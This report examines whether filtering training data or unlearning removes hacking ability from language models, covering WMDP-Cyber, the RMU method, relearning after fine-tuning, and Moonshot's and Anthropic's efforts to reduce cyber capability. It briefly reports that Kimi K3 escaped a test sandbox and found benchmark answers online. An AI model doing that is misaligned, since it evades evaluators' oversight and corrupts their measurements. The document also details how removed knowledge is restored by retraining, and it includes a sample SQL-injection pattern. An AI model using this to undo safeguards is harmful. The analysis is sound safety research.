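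Training on material late may also be a poor substitute for training on it early, since the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models performed worse than the unfiltered one even after training on the missing biology.

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a model may learn most of what matters from a few documents. When each was used alone, RedSage's hand-picked sources raised the average by 3.6 points, while its much larger body of web text raised it by 1.9. Training on MiST's rewritten documents worked better than training on about 2.4 billion tokens of raw security text, which included the Primus data. Primus found the opposite pattern, with web text raising the total score by 11.5 per cent and the curated seed collection raising it by only 2.1 per cent. The quality of a collection evidently matters more than whether someone chose it by hand.

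A filter that caught 90 per cent of the 15.3 billion tokens that Yu and colleagues found in FineWeb would still leave 1.5 billion, more than 20 times the size of MiST's original collection. The leftover pages would be less useful than MiST's, because nobody would have selected or rewritten them. But a popular tutorial exists in many copies, and a model can learn from any copy the filter misses. Extra copies add little, because when Yu and colleagues trained on two samples of 0.23 billion tokens, the model trained on the sample without duplicates did significantly better. Filtering out most copies of a document may therefore remove a much smaller share of the knowledge than of the tokens.

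The added text was also mostly vulnerability records, ATT&CK pages and company websites, which a filter aimed at attacks might well keep. The largest gains came on tests about CVE entries, and they mainly show that a model gets better at using a catalogue after studying it. They do not show how much a model would lose if its developer removed only working exploits and the write-ups that explain them.

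Finally, some of the gain may come from making existing knowledge easier to draw out rather than from adding new knowledge, because specialised models are trained on their security text near the end of training. Ovadia and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often works this way. Filtering would not cause a loss matching this part of the gain.

### How to measure the relation directly

A direct test would train one model on an ordinary corpus and otherwise identical models on the same corpus with half, 90 per cent, 99 per cent or all of the security text replaced by an equal amount of general text. The researchers would then continue pretraining the ordinary model on extra security text, as Cisco and Trend Micro did. If the gain from this extra training predicted the losses from filtering, developers could use cheap experiments with added text to estimate the effect of an expensive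 filter.

Training a model with an equal amount of unrelated technical writing removed, instead of security content, would show whether any loss was specific to security. Continuing to pretrain a fully filtered model on the removed documents would show how much of the missing skill a user could restore after release.

The tests would have to include tasks as well as questions, so the models would have to be large enough to complete some of the tasks. Models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* might score zero on ExploitGym whether or not their training data was filtered, as Microsoft's specialised model did. Easier tasks could still show a difference between the filtered and unfiltered models, such as the 100 challenges in InterCode-CTF, which come from a high-school-level hacking competition.

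## What do benchmarks of hazardous-knowledge removal show for cybersecurity?

Nobody appears to have run the direct test of a filter described above, but since 2024 researchers have repeatedly removed security knowledge from trained models and measured the drop in their scores on WMDP-Cyber. The best methods lower a small model's score almost to chance. They often remove ordinary computer security knowledge as well, and much of what they remove returns after a little further training. WMDP-Cyber tests only knowledge of attacks and the ability to read code, and no study appears to have checked whether a model with a lower score is worse at carrying out an attack.

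### The questions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, basing them on the stages of a cyberattack, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

| Part of WMDP-Cyber | Questions |
|---|---|
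| Background knowledge | 271 |
| Reconnaissance: gathering information about the target | 20 |
| Weaponisation: finding a vulnerability and building an exploit | 1,242 |
| Exploitation: launching the exploit | 272 |
| Post-exploitation: keeping control of the machine unnoticed | 182 |

Li and colleagues concentrated on weaponisation because it is often the hardest stage, and because people with much less skill can use an exploit once someone has packaged it. Of the weaponisation questions, 283 include low-level processor instructions, 300 include a function from a program, and 298 include network data. The other 361 cover further topics. The full test includes questions about using well-known security tools.

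The following question is invented, and easier than most of the real ones:

*Papercrane reserves 64 bytes for a document's title and copies the title there without checking its length. What happens if the title is 80 bytes long?*

- A. Papercrane drops the last 16 bytes.
- B. The last 16 bytes overwrite neighbouring memory.
- C. The operating system enlarges the reserved space.
- D. The compiler reports an error.

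The correct answer is B. The test program takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model does not have to write anything. A model with no relevant knowledge would score about 25 per cent.

Li and colleagues asked about knowledge close to the dangerous kind so that the benchmark would not serve as a manual. For cybersecurity, this meant topics such as reverse engineering, which is more specialized than knowing that ransomware is malware but falls short of the ability to attack a power grid. The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive, and lawyers checked the benchmark against U.S. export controls. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, but not the cyber questions, because most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry.

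### How RMU works

Li and colleagues introduced the benchmark along with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for text about hacking and to leave its activations for other text unchanged.

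The method needs two collections of text. The cyber "forget" set came from a keyword search of GitHub, after which a language model rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content and the team kept those with at least 9. The "retain" set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training then goes as follows:

1. Make a frozen copy of the model, to serve as a reference.
2. Choose a random direction *u*, a list of numbers with length 1, and keep it fixed.
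3. Run a forget passage through the model and measure how far its activations at one chosen layer are from a large multiple of *u*.
4. Run a retain passage through both the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are at the same layer.
5. Adjust the parameters of that layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, then repeat with new passages.

The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

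*L* = *F* + *α* × *R*

*F* = the average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* × *u*‖² over the tokens *t* of the forget passages

*R* = the average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* of the retain passages

Here *h*(*t*) stands for the activations of the model in training at token *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) for those of the frozen copy. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. *c* sets how large the useless activations should become, and *α* sets the weight given to preserving activations on ordinary text.

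Suppose each token had only two activations, *u* was (0.6, 0.8) and *c* was 10, so the target was (6, 8). A forget token with activations (1, 2) would contribute 5² + 6² = 61 to *F*, and training would push it towards (6, 8). If the same training moved a Wikipedia token from (2, 1) to (2, 2), that would add 1 to *R*, which a large *α* would penalize heavily.

In an earlier version of the method, the team tried to push the activations in a direction that represented a novice's understanding. Further experiments showed that the direction did not matter and the effect came from making the activations larger, so that later layers could no longer process them.

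Li and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge from Yi-34B, the larger of their first two models, without retraining it. They used an automated search for strings of characters that force a model to answer, testing one question per subject. The search took fewer than 50 steps to get an answer from the original model, but after 2,500 steps the unlearned one still produced only stray letters and punctuation. A model trained without any text about browser exploits would probably write a fluent, wrong answer, whereas RMU had left the model unable to handle the subject at all.

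### Results in 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models, targeting biology and cybersecurity together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after. The last two columns are subjects within MMLU.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, all subjects | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 50 → 49 | 65 → 45 |
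| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 63 → 57 | 84 → 46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 64 → 67 | 80 → 58 |

RMU removed about four-fifths of each model's margin above random guessing on WMDP-Cyber. Three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B did far worse. The one that lowered the cyber score the most, to 35.0 per cent, also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1 to 40.7 per cent.

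RMU largely preserved scores in general knowledge and computer science, but computer security scores fell by 20 to 38 points. The MMLU security questions are introductory, and defenders need much of the knowledge they cover. The drop is partly due to the choice of retain set, since Wikipedia articles give the model few examples of security knowledge it should keep. Li and colleagues also collected harmless text about operating systems, databases and programming, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. They suggested giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved security professionals the original, much like the separate specialist model discussed earlier.

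### Results in 2025 and 2026

Most later work uses Zephyr-7B, a chat model from 2023, so the scores are comparable. In *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025), the best cyber result came from a version of gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse so that the model gets worse at predicting the text it is meant to forget. This lowered the model's WMDP-Cyber score to 31.9 per cent, but its MMLU score also fell by 17 points.

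*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports 26.0 per cent with an added training step and 28.9 without it. On the paper's combined score for forgetting and MMLU, the new method gets 0.674 and RMU, then almost two years old, gets 0.677. If the combined score is a harmonic mean, which reproduces RMU's figure, the new method's MMLU score must have dropped to about 52.

The best balance comes from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026). Its method redirects the model's activations at run time without changing any parameters. It lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent while lowering MMLU by less than one point. The method would suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but someone who downloaded the weights could leave out the redirection.

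| Method on Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Cyber, before and after | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, 2024 | 44.0 → 28.2 | −1.0 |
| Module-aware gradient ascent, 2025 | 44.5 → 31.9 | −17.0 |
| Contrastive shaping, 2026 | 44.0 → 26.0 | about −6 (inferred) |
| Gated redirection, 2026 | 43.1 → 26.5 | −0.9 |

These last scores may already be too low. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which cut the WMDP-Cyber score of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 58 to 37 per cent, people read a sample of 128 of the questions and judged 20 of them harmless. A method that removed only dangerous knowledge would leave the model guessing on the other 108 and answering these 20 as well as before. Gemma would then score

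(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

and if it got all 20 harmless questions right, it would score 37 per cent. The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, starting from 44 per cent, gives 28, which is where RMU already was in 2024. A score of 26 suggests that the model has lost the harmless knowledge too, although the sample is small and other readers might sort the questions differently.

*AGT^AO* (2026) labels one answer as dangerous knowledge even though an administrator could use it to protect a network. The answer is that a Windows password of more than 15 characters prevents the computer from creating an LM hash, an old and weak way of storing passwords.

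### Cybersecurity compared with biology

Models score lower on the cyber questions even before unlearning. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues included as an upper bound, got only 55.3 per cent of them right, compared with 82.2 per cent in biology. A drop in points therefore looks smaller in cybersecurity, and the share of the margin above guessing that each method removes is a fairer comparison. On this measure, RMU did slightly better in biology for all three models. The difference was largest on Yi-34B, where RMU removed 89 per cent of the margin in biology and 84 per cent in cybersecurity.

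The gap was much wider for module-aware gradient ascent, which removed 94 per cent of the margin in biology but only 65 per cent in cybersecurity. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also found RMU less effective on the cyber questions, and suggested that the cyber forget set is too small for such methods. A larger set might close part of the gap, but *Mark, Don't Erase* found that cyber knowledge also overlaps more with knowledge the model needs for other purposes.

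In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured this kind of spillover for 12 unlearning methods on four models. They calculated each model's perplexity on the text to forget, on text from the same field that the model should keep, and on general Wikipedia text. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. RMU raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of about 10,000 on the forget text and about 100 on the neighbouring text, and left it unchanged on Wikipedia. These figures average biology and cybersecurity. A check that used only general text would have missed the damage to neighbouring text. Three of the 12 methods hardly changed the model's parameters in any way that mattered for either subject.

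### Effects on coding

For a general-purpose model, it matters most whether the model can still program, but the usual tests do not measure this. Li and colleagues used MMLU and a test of conversation, and *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) added tests of truthfulness and school mathematics. The closest MMLU subject, college computer science, consists of exam questions about computing, and a model can do well on them without writing a working program.

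Even on college computer science, results vary greatly with the method. In *AGT^AO*, the new method left the score at 51.0 per cent, against 50.0 before unlearning, while another method lowered it to 15.0. That is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the model was probably no longer answering sensibly. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) found the same pattern on subjects related to biology and security. Two of its comparison methods came close to 25 per cent on WMDP but also lost a great deal on MMLU, so a low WMDP score does not show that a method forgot selectively. The paper's own method did better on both measures, though its MMLU score was still below the original model's.

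RMU may also damage coding skill. In 881 of the WMDP-Cyber questions, 44 per cent of the total, the model has to read processor instructions, a function or network data. A method that removed only facts about attacks should leave most of this ability intact. If Zephyr-7B had kept its original overall accuracy of 44 per cent on these questions and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 33 per cent after RMU. It scored 28.2 per cent. This is only suggestive, because Zephyr-7B may have been worse at the reading questions to begin with, but it is consistent with RMU disrupting a model whenever the text looks like security work. Developers could test for damage to coding skill by having a model write functions and fix bugs before and after unlearning, but nobody appears to have published such a test for a model that had lost its cyber knowledge.

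### Whether the knowledge returns

Li and colleagues first tested this by applying an early version of their method to Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, and then fine-tuning the model on the cyber forget set. Its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They concluded that the method does not protect open-weight models and recommended it mainly for companies that keep control of their models.

Later methods have not solved the problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested withstood fine-tuning, and nearly all of the WMDP-Bio score had returned after 200 training steps. Applying the unlearning step again after fine-tuning restored part of the effect, and a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers could do this. Ataee and Triantafillou cite work in which supposedly forgotten knowledge returned after a single fine-tuning step,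 or after the model's parameters were rounded to save memory.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) ran retraining tests on both WMDP-Cyber and WMDP-Bio. Among models with almost identical scores after unlearning, those made with its technique recovered less of the missing knowledge when retrained. Still, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), nobody can yet certify that an unlearning method has removed knowledge rather than hidden it.

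Unlearning results are a poor guide to how long a cyber filter's effect would last, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* held up much better against fine-tuning than unlearned models did. Unlearning results are more useful for showing how closely dangerous and harmless security knowledge are connected, which is just as much a problem for filtering.

### Recall and practical exploitation

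Li and colleagues intended a low WMDP score to mean that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They did not claim that a high score means the model is dangerous, because it might be unable to use the knowledge. To check their interpretation of low scores in biology, they used 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Unlearning lowered accuracy on these about as much as on the public questions. They ran no such check for cybersecurity.

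A benchmark of hazardous-knowledge removal would be harder to design for cybersecurity, because so much of hacking is a skill. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as particular facts, from capabilities, which combine many pieces of knowledge and are spread more widely through a model's parameters. A harmful capability can therefore emerge from pieces that are each harmless.

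A model could lose its recall of facts but keep its practical skill. If a developer removed everything a model knew about the names and options of penetration-testing tools, its score on the exploitation and post-exploitation questions would fall. An agent running on that model could still find the Papercrane flaw by reading the source code, and it could look up a tool's options in the manual on the machine.

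Textbooks and encyclopedia articles explain what most attacks are, so a filter that removed only exploit code and detailed write-ups could leave a model able to answer many WMDP-Cyber questions. The model might still be much worse at turning a memory error into control of a server.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) notes that it is difficult to write multiple-choice questions that accurately reflect offensive work and that models cannot have memorised. Developers often assess new models with both knowledge tests and hacking challenges. Amazon, for example, lists theoretical knowledge and hacking-competition challenges separately in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). But that report assesses a finished model, so it does not show how removing knowledge affects the two measures.

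No study appears to have measured both hazardous-knowledge benchmark scores and the ability to build exploits on the same model before and after removal. One obstacle is that Zephyr-7B is probably too weak to build exploits even before unlearning, and so may be the largest model Ataee and Triantafillou tested, which has 32 billion parameters.

A single average score also doesn't show which abilities a model has lost. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) proposes a more detailed diagnosis of what a model has forgotten, and its cyber topics range from phishing and password cracking to exploit development and hiding stolen data. WMDP-Cyber's questions already have categories, so researchers could report separately whether a model has lost the ability to answer questions about attack tools or questions that involve reading code.

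### Models trained from scratch on filtered data

Some other unlearning benchmarks include a reference model trained without the material in question. This is a better baseline than guessing because it shows how a model behaves if it never learned the material. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) used three such benchmarks. WMDP-Cyber has no reference model. *Contrastive Representation Shaping* calls retraining infeasible for knowledge that a model picks up from the whole web, so it uses the guessing rate instead, while noting that a retrained model would probably score higher.

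No one appears to have published a WMDP-Cyber score for a model trained from scratch on cyber-filtered data. The best-documented filtering experiments concern biology, weapons and medicine. Rathi and Radford filtered out individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, and their largest models did only as well on medical text as unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power.

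The nearest case in cybersecurity is the Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its developers kept exploit collections, malware source code and operational attack techniques out of its training data, then tested it on 50 hacking challenges from Irregular, 40 on individual skills and 10 on longer attack scenarios. They had also trained Beam to refuse cyber requests, so a low score could come from the filter, the refusals or the model's limits. They say better software for running the model as an agent would probably raise its scores. Moonshot also used a practical exploit test for its filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro.

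Even if the filter worked perfectly, a cyber-filtered model should probably score above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on WMDP-Cyber, because it would still have learned to program and should get many of the 881 reading questions right. If an unfiltered model answered 60 per cent of each type of question correctly, a filtered model that matched it on the reading questions and guessed on the rest would score about 41 per cent. A score close to 25 per cent would be a reason to check whether the filter had also damaged the model's coding ability.

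## What happened when developers removed cyber data from released models?

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyber data from the later training stages of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model still solved about four-fifths of the tasks on the company's own exploit test, compared with about nine-tenths for a version trained with the data, and the gap is small enough to be chance. Moonshot appears to be the only developer that has published exploit scores for a released model both with and without such a removal. Anthropic tried to reduce the hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.7 six months earlier, but it has published much less about the attempt.

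### Where the skill came from

Moonshot AI's launch post of October 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3 that used substantially more computing for post-training, with reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once. According to Maier's summary of the post's discussion of security (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as Moonshot scaled up post-training. The company traced this to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

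Maier's conclusion that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, and that the skill came along with broad coding data, is only partly convincing. A security task in reinforcement learning rewards the model for succeeding at security work, whatever the developer's reason for including it. The mid-training content fits Maier's explanation better, since a large collection of code inevitably contains security bug reports and fixes.

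Moonshot's removal of cyber data was narrower than a pretraining filter. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from "the training corpus", which could include pretraining data. But K3.1 Pro is built on K3, and filtering K3's pretraining data would have meant retraining a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. Moonshot apparently did not do this, so K3.1 Pro probably learned from whatever exploit write-ups and exploit code were in K3's pretraining data.

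It is less clear how Moonshot filtered the mid-training data. The finished K3 would already have learned from the security content in its own mid-training data. Moonshot could have built K3.1 Pro from a copy of K3 saved before that stage, or it could have given the finished K3 another round of mid-training and filtered only the new data. In the second case, K3.1 Pro would have kept what K3 learned in the first round. Maier does not settle this, or explain how Moonshot recognised security content or how much it removed. If the company relied on labels or keywords, it would have missed changes like the Papercrane maintainers' "handle long titles", which teach something about memory flaws without mentioning security.

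### The exploit test

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test called xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's usual defences on. For the unfiltered version, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts.

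If Papercrane were one of the tasks, a document that only crashed the program would receive no credit. The test therefore mainly measures exploitation, the part of hacking that seemed most likely to depend on specialised material and practice.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models. The counts in the table below are inferred from the percentages. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate, calculated from each count.

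| Model | Published score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 | 17 to 55% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, cyber data removed | 81.0% | 17 | 60 to 92% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 | 65 to 95% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro version without the removal | 90.5% | 19 | 71 to 97% |

Moonshot does not appear to have published the number of tasks, but the percentages narrow it down. Because a model can only solve a whole number of tasks, a test with fewer than 200 tasks can produce a score of 33.3 per cent only if the total is divisible by 3, and 85.7 per cent only if it is divisible by 7. The total would then have to be a multiple of 21. A total of 21 also fits the other two scores, since 17/21 is 81.0 per cent and 19/21 is 90.5 per cent. This assumes that all the models attempted the same tasks and that each score is the share solved,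 not an average of several runs.

### Two tasks out of 21

The released version failed twice as many tasks as the version trained with cyber data, but the test had only 21 tasks, so the difference was between four failures (19 per cent) and two (9.5 per cent).

Fisher's exact test estimates how often a difference at least this large would arise if the two versions were equally good. For 19 and 17 successes out of 21, the probability is about 0.66, so the result is quite compatible with no effect. The test treats the two versions as if they had faced separate sets of tasks. A task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive, but it would not find a significant difference either. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if the released version failed the same two tasks as the other version plus two more. The versions would then differ on only two tasks, and both differences would favour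 the same version half the time by chance.

With 42 tasks, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.35. At the same percentages, the p-value would fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05 with about 126 tasks. If Moonshot's evaluation is that large, removing the data had a real but modest effect.

Even then, an attacker might be able to make up the difference by trying more often. Suppose that every attempt at every task has the same chance *p* of success and that attempts are independent. The chance of solving a task within three attempts is then

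1 − (1 − *p*)³.

Solving 19 of 21 tasks corresponds to a *p* of about 54 per cent, and solving 17 to about 42 per cent. On these assumptions, the released version would solve 89 per cent of the tasks within four attempts and 94 per cent within five, so one or two extra attempts would cancel the effect of the removal. Extra attempts would probably help less in practice, because real attempts are not independent and some flaws may be beyond a model however often it tries. But someone who runs the model on their own machines can try hundreds of times.

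The improvement over K3, in contrast, is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the test has 21 tasks, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.004 for a difference at least as large as 7 versus 17. So the model that Moonshot released after removing the cyber data was much better at building exploits than the one it had released in July.

### Why most of the skill remained

On the same count, the extra training let the unfiltered version solve 12 more tasks than K3, and the released version kept 10 of those 12. So the data Moonshot removed accounts for at most a sixth of the gain.

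General training on long coding tasks probably explains part of the rest. On Moonshot's own test of long programming projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent, against 55.95 for K3. Skills that help with these projects, such as testing a guess, reading an error and changing the plan, also help with exploits, and in ExploitGym the more persistent models solved more tasks. A small gain in coding could produce a large gain in exploitation if K3 often came close to a working exploit but failed at the last steps.

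Another possible explanation is that K3 had already learned the techniques from public write-ups in its unfiltered pretraining data, but could not carry them out reliably until general coding practice made that knowledge usable. If so, a model trained without the write-ups would have gained much less from the same practice, and filtering every training stage would have a larger effect than filtering only the later ones. Moonshot's experiment cannot rule this out, because both versions started from K3.

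The filter may also have left in much relevant practice, because the general coding tasks Moonshot kept probably include diagnosing crashes and fixing memory errors.

Moonshot could have learned more by training four versions: one with all the data, one without the security content in mid-training, one without the security tasks in reinforcement learning, and one without either. Its published comparison covers only the first and last, so it is impossible to tell which removal mattered. Training all four would be expensive with models of this size, and a test with 21 tasks would have been too small to separate the effects anyway.

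### How difficult the test is

K3.1 Pro's 81 per cent does not mean that it can exploit four out of five new vulnerabilities. K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's xdev-bench-hard, but it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 V8 flaws in UK AISI and CAISI's test, and it solved at most 70 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks in Z.ai's measurements. Moonshot's test is therefore probably easier than the other two, at least for this family of models. The hint, the three attempts and the choice of vulnerabilities, which Moonshot has not made public, may all make it easier.

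An easy test could also hide an effect. When both versions solve nearly every task, their scores can't differ much, and the test may lack the tasks that need the most specialised technique. On tasks with harder flaws, such as those in V8's compilers, the removal might have lowered the released model's score by considerably more than 9.5 points, or not at all if neither version could solve them.

Another reason for caution about all of Moonshot's scores is that the agents may have had internet access during the test. Maier does not mention whether they did, but Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test sandbox and found a benchmark's answers online. Exploits for recently disclosed flaws are often public within days, as they were for React2Shell, so an agent that reached the internet could have copied some. In that case, the test would partly have measured the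 ability to search, which removing training data would hardly affect.

### The effect on coding

Moonshot aimed to remove hacking skill while keeping general coding ability, and the released model does code well. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 65.7 per cent, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Maier points out that these scores are not directly comparable. Moonshot ran its own model at maximum reasoning effort, mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, and took its competitors' scores from a mixture of public leaderboards, other companies' reports and its own runs.

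These scores cannot show whether the removal hurt the model's coding without the unfiltered version's scores for comparison. Moonshot had both versions, so it must have been able to compare them, but it appears to have published only the released model's scores. If the two versions scored the same on Terminal-Bench, developers would have good evidence that they can remove security data from the later stages of training without harming a model's coding. If the unfiltered version scored two points higher, which would have put it ahead of Opus 5.5, some developers would hesitate to remove the data.

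### After the weights appeared

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face, so outsiders can now test the model. A month later, nobody appears to have published an independent test of its skill with exploits or a technical report giving the size and contents of xdev-bench-hard.

Moonshot also does not say in its launch post whether further training would restore the missing skill. It probably would not take much, because the released model already solves most of the tasks, it probably retains what K3 learned in pretraining, and the ExploitBench practice environments are public. The main obstacle is the model's size. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these fill about 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of a single graphics processor,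 and training needs considerably more memory than running the model. A criminal could repeat the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models with two rented processors, but retraining K3.1 Pro would require the resources of a well-funded organisation.

The most important comparison for judging the filtering is between the two versions after the same amount of retraining on exploits. If the released version caught up within a few hundred steps, removing the data would have delayed misuse very little. Only Moonshot can make that comparison, because it has not released the unfiltered version.

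### Moonshot's release policy

Moonshot explained the removal by saying that it aims not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company thinks K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it remains behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that hacking capability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

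The rule's main weakness is that it compares an open model with closed ones. For someone blocked by Anthropic's classifiers, the relevant comparison is with the best model they can run without restrictions. In Moonshot's own figures, the released K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model, while the unfiltered version scored above it. By this rough measure, removing the data kept Moonshot from raising the level of freely available models, but each gap was only one task if the test has 21.

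The rule also has no fixed upper limit. Each time a closed developer releases a stronger model, the level that Moonshot may release rises, even if the new level would let inexperienced people attack systems they could not attack before. Moonshot could answer that defenders gain from the same increase, and that people with access to the strongest closed models will already have found and fixed many flaws. But three months is a short time for that, and many owners of Papercrane servers would not have installed the update by then.

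Maier objects that outsiders cannot check the central claim because it rests on an in-house test. Maier also gives no scores for the closed models on xdev-bench-hard. Without those scores, it is unclear whether the unfiltered version would have broken the rule or whether Moonshot removed the data as an extra precaution.

The company may have had another reason to be careful. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that a week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft cites the risk to critical infrastructure and core government systems. Such rules could matter a great deal to a developer of open models, because publishing weights makes a model available in every country at once, but the article does not connect the two events.

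Delaying a release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, gives defenders a head start but doesn't change the eventual model, whereas removing data changes the model everyone receives. A developer that doubted its filter could do both.

### Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a related effort. It said that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them more than its other abilities.

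Anthropic does not appear to have published its method or the scores of a version trained without that method. Anthropic may have removed data, but it could equally have changed the rewards in reinforcement learning or used unlearning. The case is therefore weak evidence about filtering in particular.

The exploit benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether the reduction worked. Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6, as expected if it had. But on ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 until the last two stages. A model that had lost most of its knowledge of exploitation should not have kept up with GPT-5.5 in gaining control of memory.

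Wang and colleagues saw that Opus 4.7 had a habit of giving up early, which may reconcile these results. Anthropic's intervention might have caused this habit, but successive models differ in many other ways, so the cause might be unrelated. Either way, giving up early is a different limitation from not knowing how to proceed. A user might overcome it by telling the model that the flaw is exploitable and that it should keep trying, and someone with the weights of such a model could probably train the habit away more easily than they could teach a missing technique.

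## Does insecure code in training data make models write insecure code?

Models write insecure code at least partly because they learn insecure patterns from public code. Training on cleaner code reduces the flaws that automatic scanners can detect, with almost no loss in how often the code works. But the strongest models have now learned most of the rules for writing secure code and often detect their own mistakes on review. Training on flawed code, and on what people have written about it, probably helps them learn this.

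### A flaw that imitation reproduces

Public code includes student exercises, abandoned projects and tutorial examples that leave out safety checks to stay short. Nobody reviews most of it for security. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran Semgrep, a scanner that matches code against patterns of known mistakes, on 4.4 million Python functions from a large open code collection. It flagged 4.98 per cent of them. Most of the problems concerned style or maintenance, but about a fifth of the flagged functions, or about 1 per cent of the total, had a security problem. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a different scanner, Bandit, on 113,811 Python functions and flagged about 6 per cent, including some false alarms.

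One of the commonest flaws involves databases. Suppose that Papercrane's programmers add a login page, which has to look up the visitor's name in a table of users. They could write the database command in either of these ways:

| Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|
| `db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")` | `db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", [name])` |

The unsafe version puts whatever the visitor typed directly into the text of the command. A quotation mark in the input ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command, so a stranger can change what the command does. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The safe version sends the command and the name separately, so the database always treats the name as a name. Both versions find the right user when people type ordinary names, so a programmer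 who only checks that the page works will not notice the difference.

A language model learns from its training data how often secure and insecure versions follow similar code. It then tends to produce the most likely continuation, which may not be the best one.

### Copilot in 2021

The first systematic test of this was on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model trained on code from GitHub. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs, most of them based on a list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness. Each program was free of flaws but stopped at a point where a careless continuation would introduce one. Copilot supplied up to 25 continuations for each. The team discarded those that would not compile and checked the remaining 1,689 programs with GitHub's scanner CodeQL and by hand. About 40 per cent were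 vulnerable.

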